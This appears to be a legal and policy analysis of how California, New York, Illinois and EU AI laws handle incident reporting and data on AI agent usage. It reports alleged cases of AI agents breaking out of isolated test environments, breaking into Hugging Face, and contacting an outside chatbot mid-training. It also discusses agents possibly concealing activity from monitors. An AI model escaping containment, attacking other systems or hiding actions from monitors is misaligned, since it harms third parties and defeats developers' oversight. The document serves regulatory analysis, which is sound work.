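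The third kind is loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but the event doesn't qualify because nobody was physically hurt. It still wouldn't qualify if the agents had broken into a hundred companies, as long as nobody was injured and the damage stayed below the catastrophic threshold. The injury condition can exclude serious failures by software agents, because they mostly act on accounts, files and servers, where a failure can easily leave everyone unharmed.

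That leaves the fourth definition, deception, which doesn't require an injury. It is the only definition with an exclusion for evaluations, and it excludes only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to subvert its controls. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking. The models were told to hack but, as KQED put it, "not told to leave the building". KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

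The harder question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The statute requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", so deceiving Hugging Face doesn't count. Breaking out of an isolated environment subverts a control, but it doesn't necessarily deceive the developer. Evidence that the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors, or disguised it as something harmless, would make the case much stronger. The state would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised attack on another company seems like reasonable evidence of that.

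On the facts in these accounts, OpenAI probably didn't have to file an incident report, and the best argument that it did depends on what its logs show about concealment. The Office could also have learned of the break-in from an internal-use summary, if OpenAI reassessed its risks afterwards and treated the test as internal use. But the summary would not have had to mention Hugging Face, the number of agents or the four days over which they acted.

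### What OpenAI and the state said about reporting it

OpenAI didn't answer KQED's questions. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. That statement doesn't show whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and the public can't find out through a records request because these reports are exempt.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told KQED that he still considered it strong and that his work wasn't finished. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500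 from each defendant for every violation, whereas a violation of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The choice of grounds suggests that Bonta isn't relying mainly on SB 53, though a claim about "unlawful" practices could in principle draw on other statutes.

The suit has already brought out more about OpenAI's agents than the act requires the company to publish. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said the company had failed to give detailed information on dozens of the other incidents. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort"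 to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

One allegation shows what usage data could add to an incident report. The complaint says that on 20 September an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. That delay is relevant to the second usage measure, the length of unattended runs, and the sixth, human interventions. If similar figures existed for all 80 incidents, an official could see whether OpenAI was getting faster at stopping its agents. The state got its information by investigating, which takes far more effort than reading a form.

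### Proposals to widen the reports

Six days before the suit, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues to putting SB 53 into practice. They see the act as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and to strengthen the system for evaluating models. They also ask how the Office should sort the incident information it receives by urgency.

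Several contributors have ties to the law or to the companies it covers. Singer co-wrote the California Report that the legislature drew on, one member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Their criticism that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" therefore comes from people broadly sympathetic to its approach.

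The act relies heavily on trusting what companies report about internal use and provides little verification. An official who receives a two-paragraph summary has no stated right to see the evidence behind it, although the Carnegie report argues that the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. Requiring companies to attach a few standard figures, such as the number of agents and the longest unattended runs, would at least let the Office compare one quarter with the next, but verifying those figures would require access to records.

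On 18 November, the state made its own proposals, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing through development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. California's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

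Two of the details matter most for usage data. The agency would cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline wouldn't have changed the outcome for Hugging Face, because events outside the four definitions have no deadline. A wider definition could have changed it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, also defines incidents more broadly.

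The computing figure would measure internal use, which SB 53 doesn't now require companies to do. It would cover part of the fifth usage measure, tasks and sectors, by showing how much of a company's computing goes into one important task. It wouldn't show how many agents did the work or whether anyone supervised them. A company might remove the people in charge of decisions without changing how much computing it uses, and a rise in computing wouldn't necessarily mean it had removed them.

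All of this needs legislation. Members can introduce bills when the Legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

### Whether the 2026 auditing laws open usage records

California also passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September, the Governor ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans and speed up work on the two auditing laws (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

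An outside auditor with access to a developer's logs could check all six usage measures, at least for the developer's own agents. The official descriptions of these laws cover who may act as an auditor and what standards an audit must meet, but they don't mention a duty on developers to hire an auditor or a right for auditors to see usage records. A California Assembly analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of SB 813 describes a state commission that would write standards for auditors and could suspend or end their registration. The commission would also designate the best-qualified auditors as verification organisations, which could judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

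The agency's November recommendations also suggest that SB 813 did not make independent testing compulsory, since they propose doing so. The agency suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose and hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues.

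For now, an auditor probably sees usage records only if the developer agrees to show them. METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal use worked that way. The two laws could make later access rules easier to write, because the state would already have a list of approved auditors. A further law would have to require developers to open their records and specify whether those records include logs of customers' agent runs or only pre-release tests.

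## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York and Illinois have adopted frontier AI laws that share most of SB 53's wording, and neither requires developers to disclose any of the six usage measures. Each law has a provision that could still lead developers to share some usage data. In New York, a state office may be able to order extra reports. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, and the auditor may need to see usage records.

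### The autonomy clause in New York's 2025 bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) is the first version of New York's law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, about three months before Newsom approved SB 53. It came closer to addressing agents than SB 53 did. It required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours, and one kind of safety incident was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The other kinds were critical harm, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model.

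Autonomous behaviour counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. If the hospital's booking agent had emailed a thousand patients without being asked, it would have acted autonomously, but the emails would hardly be evidence of an increased risk of harm on that scale. The Hugging Face break-in would have fit this clause much better than it fit SB 53, because the clause required neither an injury nor deception of the developer.

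Even so, the clause would have produced very little usage data. It covered only behaviour that no user had requested, and users request most of what agents do, including running overnight. A report also had to include only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description.

The 2025 bill was stricter than SB 53 about internal use. Its definition of "deploy" included a developer using its own model, except to train, develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law. A company would therefore have had to publish its safety protocol before its staff used a new model for ordinary work. It would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill had no equivalent requirement to record what staff or customers did with the model.

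Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating a second bill to change it. The second bill passed in March and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so it may have been in force for about a week before the second bill moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

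S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals and replaces the first version of the RAISE Act. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the changes bring New York closer to California. The new text replaces "safety incident" with "critical safety incident", which covers the same four kinds of incident as SB 53. It também drops the autonomy clause and the clauses on failed controls and unauthorised use. Loss of control now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York most likely adopted California's definitions as a set, rather than rejecting the autonomy clause in particular.

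### What New York requires that California doesn't

The final act keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

New York also has more control over the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can replace the three-month schedule in California by notifying the state, but needs the state's agreement in New York. Guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The department's new office can also share the summaries with other government bodies, which SB 53 doesn't provide for. Still, the act lets a company give both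 states the same two-paragraph summary unless the office adds a rule on what the summary must contain.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The statement must identify:

- the company and every name it does business under;
- its main address and its New York offices;
- its significant owners, which for a private company means anyone with 5% or more;
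- three people whom officials can contact.

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The listed items give officials someone to contact, but none concerns a model's abilities or its use.

Large developers share the cost of administering the act through fees. The act requires "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify how to calculate them. If the department based fees on how much New Yorkers used each company's models, it would have to collect usage figures to calculate the bills. Revenue would be a simpler basis, and the department seems more likely to choose it.

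In autumn 2026, New York prepared to put the duties already in the statute into practice by the start date. The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November it opened an online portal for developers to register by 1 January (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

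### Whether the New York office could require usage data

Section 1429 of the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the office its rulemaking power. The section's two sentences support different kinds of rule.

The first provision authorises rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office could use this to define "substantially modified", which the statute leaves to developers. It could perhaps also specify what an internal-use summary must contain, such as the number of agents running and the permissions they had. A developer might object that a summary can't include figures that were never in the underlying assessment. But such a rule would stay close to an existing duty, and it seems the safest way for the office to get usage data. The rule would cover only the developer's own staff and systems, not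 its customers.

The second sentence goes further by saying that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that this would help safety and transparency, consistent with the purpose of the act. The examples, introduced by "including but not limited to", are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

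Suppose the office proposed a rule requiring every large developer to report, each quarter, how many customer runs lasted over an hour with nobody stepping in. A developer that wanted to block the rule could make three arguments:

- "May consider" isn't "may require". The legislature wrote "authorized to adopt" in the sentence before, so it knew how to grant that power.
- All three examples concern incidents or safety frameworks, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it.
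- The purpose of the act is to manage catastrophic risk, and most long runs are ordinary office or coding work.

The office would have good replies. Any agency can consider an idea without permission, so the second sentence would do almost nothing if it didn't allow the office to act. "Additional" most naturally means additional to the reporting that the statute already requires. The act's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and a count of long runs fits that description better than a company's own account of its safety culture. On the third point, the act shares SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, so figures on supervision are relevant.

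The developer's first argument is the most serious, because "consider" can be read narrowly. Starting in 2028, the office must write a yearly report that includes any recommended changes to the act, so "consider" could mean that the office studies new requirements and then recommends them to the legislature. This reading is possible but somewhat strained, because the sentence appears under the heading "rulemaking authority", while the act covers the yearly report in a separate section on reporting.

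The office could probably require some usage data by rule, but some of the six measures would be easier to justify than others. The length of unattended runs, the share of actions a person approves, permissions, and human interventions all bear on whether a model could do serious damage unsupervised. The share of use that is agentic would be easy to justify as a baseline for interpreting the other measures. Tasks and sectors would be the hardest to justify. A figure for bookkeeping is mainly economic information, although one for work on power grids or in biology laboratories would bear more on the risk of serious damage.

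The office might also be able to require usage data through the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office" and be updated whenever that information materially changes. Read literally, this would let the office add a usage table to the registration form. But the next subdivision lists what the statement must identify, and everything on the list concerns who the company is and how to reach it. Requiring detailed customer statistics would stretch the provision considerably, and such figures change too quickly to suit a two-year renewal.

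A usage rule would bind only developers, so it would not fill the gaps in data on customers' agents. The Attorney General could probably enforce the rule against large developers, because the act penalises failure to transmit a document required "under this article". The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

It is less clear who could read the results. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's public records law, but that exemption wouldn't cover a new quarterly return. Companies would have to rely on the records law's general exemptions or ask the office to require only totals they are willing to see published. The office's yearly report may include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", as long as it doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. New York could publish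 industry-wide totals there if it ever collects them.

Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. The second sentence of section 1429 wouldn't be enough to require such safeguards, because it covers reporting and publication.

### What Illinois's auditor checks

Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template". Its main addition is the audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

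Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with "this Section", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. It also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor must compare what the company does with what it has promised.

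Incident reporting is in section 15, so the audit does not cover it. An auditor would still look at how a company identifies incidents, because that is one of the ten topics in its framework, but would not have to check whether the company reported a particular incident within 72 hours.

The auditor needs relevant technical expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the most direct ways of buying a favourable report. METR's Rif Saurous also described to California's senators a "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The rules don't remove that pressure, because a developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

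### Whether the auditor sees usage records

The act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but it doesn't mention usage records. Whether the auditor can see logs of agent runs depends mostly on what the developer promises in its framework.

Two invented frameworks for Model X show the difference. In the first, the developer promises to stop any customer's agent that runs for more than two hours without human contact, and to have a person review the case within a day. To check this, an auditor has to see how many runs passed two hours, how many the company stopped and how long the reviews took. Those figures cover much of the second and sixth usage measures. In the second framework, the developer promises to "monitor deployment for emerging risks in line with best practice".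 An auditor could reasonably accept a description of the monitoring system and a meeting with the team that runs it.

The audit therefore makes specific promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, because an auditor can tell whether a company broke a two-hour limit much more easily than whether it broke a promise to follow best practice. This gives companies that want clean audits a reason to write vaguer frameworks, and the act sets no minimum level of detail that would stop them.

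An auditor may have a firmer basis for requesting records of a company's internal use of agents than of its customers' use. Every framework must describe how the company manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Anthropic has published the share of its internal agents' decisions that a monitor blocked, and an auditor checking that kind of control would have good grounds to request the records behind the figure. The ten topics cover customer use only indirectly, mainly through safeguards and incident detection.

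To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, a developer may also require auditors to read records on its premises and may limit note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for details of a company's defences, but they would make it hard to analyse millions of tool calls, which takes software and time.

### What Illinois publishes

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The report must describe any material deviations from section 10, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and explain the auditor's method and "the nature of the information reviewed".

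That last item could be useful even if the redacted report contains no usage figures. The report doesn't have to include them, and a developer could try to redact as trade secrets any that it did include. A reader might still learn that the auditor examined three months of agent logs, or only policy documents and interviews. If one company's auditor saw logs and another's didn't, legislators would have a concrete reason to ask why.

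State officials have little more access to the report than the public. The developer sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. The act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to receive some, but no clause clearly requires a developer to provide one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards, which would at least preserve it for a lawsuit.

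Illinois made a smaller change to the transparency report by requiring large developers to provide their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare the summaries across companies and over time. The summaries cover the same four items as California's, which don't include usage statistics, though the format would suit them.

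### How the three laws combine

The table compares the three laws on the points where they differ. All three bind only frontier developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Changing the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer notifies the state | The state must agree | The state seems to have to agree |
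| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Power to add reporting duties | None comparable | Arguable, under section 1429 | None comparable |
| Maximum penalty for a violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Usage measures required | None | None | None |

A company that operates in all three states will probably write one framework for all of them, because the ten topics are the same. If the framework promised quarterly figures on unattended runs, all three Attorneys General could act on a broken promise, but only Illinois requires an annual audit of whether the company kept it. Officials in California and New York could then use the published audit as evidence, even though their own laws don't require one.

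The states could also share the confidential information they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Sharing would help officials notice if a company described its internal risks differently to different states. It would help more if the summaries contained comparable numbers, which New York is the best placed of the three states to require.

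Other states may follow the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. Cities in Illinois can't add their own requirements, because the act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A federal law could displace more of Illinois's system than of California's or New York's. Those two states let developers follow an approved federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules, whereas Illinois would accept one in place of the whole act if it also required independent audits.

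## The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to report any of the six usage measures as statistics, but it comes closer to doing so than the US state laws. The European Commission can demand information that the Act doesn't list. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice have also promised to describe to the Commission how people use their most capable models. Very little of this information is made public.

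### Which models the rules cover

Nearly all the duties in this part of the Act fall on the provider of the model, which in the earlier hospital example is the laboratory. The laboratory must give some information to the software firm that built the booking agent, but not to the hospital.

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the US threshold, so a model large enough to fall under SB 53 would normally count as a systemic-risk model if its developer offered it in the EU. The Commission is reviewing the EU threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

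These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing them a year later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, largely to delay and simplify the rules for high-risk systems. It left Articles 53, 55 and 91 and Annexes XI, XII and XIII unchanged.

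### Who receives what under Article 53

Article 53 requires documents for three audiences, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the model's technical documentation. Companies that intend to build the model into their own systems receive separate information. The public gets a summary of the training content.

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for officials, and Annex XII does the same for companies building on the model. The table combines them. **The entries for Model X are invented.**

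| Required item | Who receives it | Invented entry for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model is intended to perform | Officials on request; companies building on it | Software development, research and office work |
| Kinds of AI system it can be built into | Officials on request; companies building on it | Chatbots, coding agents, browser agents |
| Acceptable use policy | Officials on request; companies building on it | No weapons work; no payments without a person's approval |
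| Release date and methods of distribution | Officials on request; companies building on it | 12 January; API and the developer's own apps |
| How the model interacts with outside software or hardware | Companies building on it | It can call tools that the customer defines |
| Tools and instructions needed to build it into a system | Officials on request; companies building on it | A software kit and a manual |
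| Design and training process | Officials on request | A description of the training stages |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Officials on request | Two totals |
| Test methods and results, for systemic-risk models | Officials on request | Scores on tests of hacking and biology |
| Summary of training content | The public | Web pages, licensed books, code |

The first five rows are the most relevant to agents, and all of them describe what the developer intends or what the model can do. The entry on distribution would show that Model X is available through an API and inside the developer's own apps, but not the share of work that passes through each. The entry on outside software comes closest to the fourth usage measure, tools and permissions granted. The software firm learns from this entry that Model X can call tools, while the usage measure would count the agents with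 permission to send email or make payments.

Article 53 improves on SB 53's transparency report in one respect, by requiring the provider to keep its documentation up to date. In the earlier example, SB 53 probably didn't require a second report when the developer of Model X added a browser agent. In the EU, the provider would have to add browser agents to the documentation if the original version hadn't listed them among the systems the model can be built into. But officials would see the change only if they asked for the documentation.

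Article 53 also exempts some open-source models. A provider that releases a model under a free licence can skip the two sets of documentation if it publishes the model's weights, its architecture and "information on model usage". That phrase most likely refers to how to use the model, such as the input it accepts and the software it needs, rather than data on how people use it. A developer whose model anyone can download has few ways to count what people do with it, so an exemption that required usage statistics would help almost nobody. The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models.

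The Model Documentation Form, a template that providers can fill in to show compliance, follows the annexes closely. It is part of the code of practice's transparency chapter, which covers the documentation duties in Annex XII and the first part of Annex XI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The form has fields for intended uses, the acceptable use policy, distribution channels and the kinds of system the model suits, and it marks which recipient gets each entry. It also has a field for the computing power needed to run the model. Providers base this figure on a standard test task, so it doesn't depend on how many customers the model has.

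### Whether the Commission could add usage to the annexes

Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments" through a delegated act, which is EU legislation that the Commission adopts itself. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. So the EU could add an item such as "the share of requests that involve tools" without going through the full legislative process. California's legislature would have to vote to make a similar change.

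A provider would have two good objections to such an amendment. Article 53 refers to "the technical documentation of the model", and figures on customers arguably document a service instead. The EU treaties also allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a new duty to produce statistics might not qualify. The Commission could answer that the annexes already cover distribution and intended tasks, which concern the market as much as the model. On this basis, one or two items on agents seem possible, but a quarterly return covering all six measures would be much harder to justify. Officials also receive Annex XI documentation only on request, so an amendment would lead to regular reports only if the Commission asked for the documentation regularly.

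### Risks from use and serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and cyberattack (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*, a copy of the text).

The duty to assess risks explicitly covers systemic risks at EU level that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. This is broader than SB 53, which limits the assessment to catastrophic risks that meet a fixed threshold of harm. A provider would find it hard to assess risks from use without knowing something about how the model is used, but Article 55 lets the provider choose its evidence and doesn't require it to publish the result.

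Providers send incident reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident to include a death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One person's injury can be enough, which is far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold. If an agent locked a hospital out of its records and a patient suffered serious harm, the model's provider would probably have to report it.

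### Why a designation criterion isn't a reporting duty

A model below the computing threshold can still become a systemic-risk model if the Commission designates it as one. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision, and a copy is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIII*. Three of the criteria look like usage data:

- the results of tests of the model's capabilities, taking into account its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to;
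- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission considers these criteria when it makes a decision, but they don't require a provider to count its users or report the count to anyone. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a separate article requires platforms to publish their user numbers every six months. The AI Act also makes user numbers relevant to a provider's duties, but it doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to publish them.

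The counts would also provide little information about agents. A firm that asks a chatbot to fix its spelling and a firm that runs 500 agents overnight would each count as one business user. Autonomy and access to tools are more relevant, but Annex XIII places them among benchmarks and evaluations, so they describe what a model does in a test rather than how much autonomy customers give it.

The Commission may never need these figures for the best-known models, because the computing threshold already covers them. User numbers matter more for a smaller model that becomes very popular. If the Commission's review led to a higher threshold, more models would fall below it, and the Commission would have more reason to ask how many people use them.

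### What the Commission can demand under Article 91

Article 91 is the strongest route to usage data in this part of the Act. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The provider must supply it. A provider that ignores a request or answers it inaccurately can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

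Which figures the Commission can demand depends on the duty it is checking. Suppose the provider of Model X assessed the risk of its agents carrying out cyberattacks as low because people supervise nearly all of them. The Commission could ask what share of actions a person approves and how long the agents run unattended, since it can't judge the assessment without knowing whether that claim is true. It would also have good grounds to ask about the agents' permissions and how often people stop them. As in New York, a figure for the agents' use in bookkeeping would be harder to justify, because it has little to do with systemic risk.

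The case for requesting usage figures is weaker for a provider that is subject only to Article 53. Its duties mostly concern documents about the model, which officials can check without knowing how many customers run agents. Officials may also struggle to justify requesting the number of business users to decide whether to designate the model. A provider breaks no rule by having 10,000 business users, so the number may not be "necessary" for assessing its compliance.

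The Commission can also request information after a substantiated request from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, if the panel needs the information for its own tasks. These include warning the AI Office about systemic risks and advising on which models to classify as carrying them. The panel could therefore ask the Commission to request user numbers or figures on autonomy before anyone suspects a breach. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

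The Commission depends on what the provider has measured, because Article 91 doesn't require a provider to keep logs or build tools to turn them into statistics. A provider that, like Anthropic, can't reliably join its customers' API requests into runs could truthfully answer that it doesn't know how long those runs last. The Commission might then argue that the provider can't have properly assessed the risks from use, which could push the provider to start measuring.

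The Commission also gets only one answer per request. It could send the same questions every quarter, but each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and a company might object that repeated requests amount to a reporting duty the Act doesn't impose. The public probably won't be able to read the documents that providers supply under Articles 53 and 55, because the Act's confidentiality rules cover them.

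### Agents that the model's own developer sells

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Under the amended Article 75, the Office has exclusive responsibility for most of these systems, while national authorities supervise most others. These systems include Claude Code and Codex, but not the hospital's booking agent, which uses another company's model.

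For a developer's own agents, the new Article 75a lets the AI Office:

- order the company to give access to the system and explain it;
- inspect premises in the EU, examine data and take copies;
- order the company to keep any data needed to assess whether it complies.

The power to order a company to keep data fills a gap in Article 91, because the AI Office could use it to stop a company from deleting its logs before anyone had examined them. For products whose developers can follow a session from start to finish, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, the Office could in principle obtain all six usage measures.

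The Office can use these powers only to supervise duties that the Act imposes, and few of those currently apply to an ordinary coding agent. The main ones are the bans on certain practices and the rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. Neither gives officials much reason to ask how long agents run unattended. They will have more reason to ask about some agents from December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems begin, including a duty to monitor them after sale. The Office can ask by "simple request", which a company may decline, or by a formal decision backed by fines.

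### What the Code of Practice makes signatories collect

Article 55 is short, and a provider needs more detail to know how to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, supply it in ten commitments. The Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting. Several of the commitments bear on usage data:

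| Part of the Code | What it covers about use | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | The model's capabilities, behaviour and effects, including in the signatory's own products | The signatory |
| Model Report | How people have used the model, and how the signatory expects them to use it | The AI Office |
| Updates to the report | Changes in use that undermine the case for the model's safety | The AI Office |
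| Incident report | The events, and related patterns found through monitoring | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public summary | Risk results and safeguards in general terms | The public, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk |

Under the monitoring measure, signatories must gather information after release to check whether a model's risks are still acceptable. Signatories that sell their own products must monitor the models inside them, including in agents such as Codex. The measure's examples of methods include user feedback, channels for reporting problems, records of breached use restrictions, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. Analysing logs could produce most of the six usage measures. But signatories only have to take the examples into account, so a company could rely on feedback forms and a search of public forums without counting anything.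 METR (2025) published a template that companies can adapt for their safety frameworks under the Code. A company could complete its section on monitoring methods by naming the methods, without giving any results.

A signatory uses the Model Report to explain to the AI Office why it considers a model safe enough to release. The report must describe how the model has been used and how the signatory expects it to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is the clearest duty to report on actual use in any of the measures examined so far, and none of the three US state laws has an equivalent. The duty also covers internal use, because a company usually tries a model on its own work before release.

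However, the Code calls for a description of use without specifying figures or definitions. For Model X, a developer might write that "customers mainly use the model for software development, increasingly through agents" (an invented example). This would cover part of the fifth measure, tasks and sectors, and hint at the first, the share of use that is agentic. Unlike with the invented return in the first section, the AI Office couldn't compare this statement with another company's report or with the same company's report six months later. But it could request the underlying figures, and Article 91 would give it good grounds to do so.

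The Model Report is more useful than a one-off document because signatories must update it. They must revise it if something materially undermines the reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems, and access to new tools. Signatories must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and "affordances" haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. Affordances are the means a model has available in use, such as tools, computing power and freedom from human oversight.

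Anthropic's switch to "auto mode" in Claude Code probably didn't require a new report in California, but under the EU's Code it plausibly changed the level of human oversight and so the model's affordances, in which case the six-monthly update would be due. It is harder to tell whether an update is due when the product stays the same but customers begin to trust it with longer runs, as Anthropic's data suggest can happen. The company might treat the affordances as unchanged and skip the update, unless the longer runs had materially weakened its case for safety.

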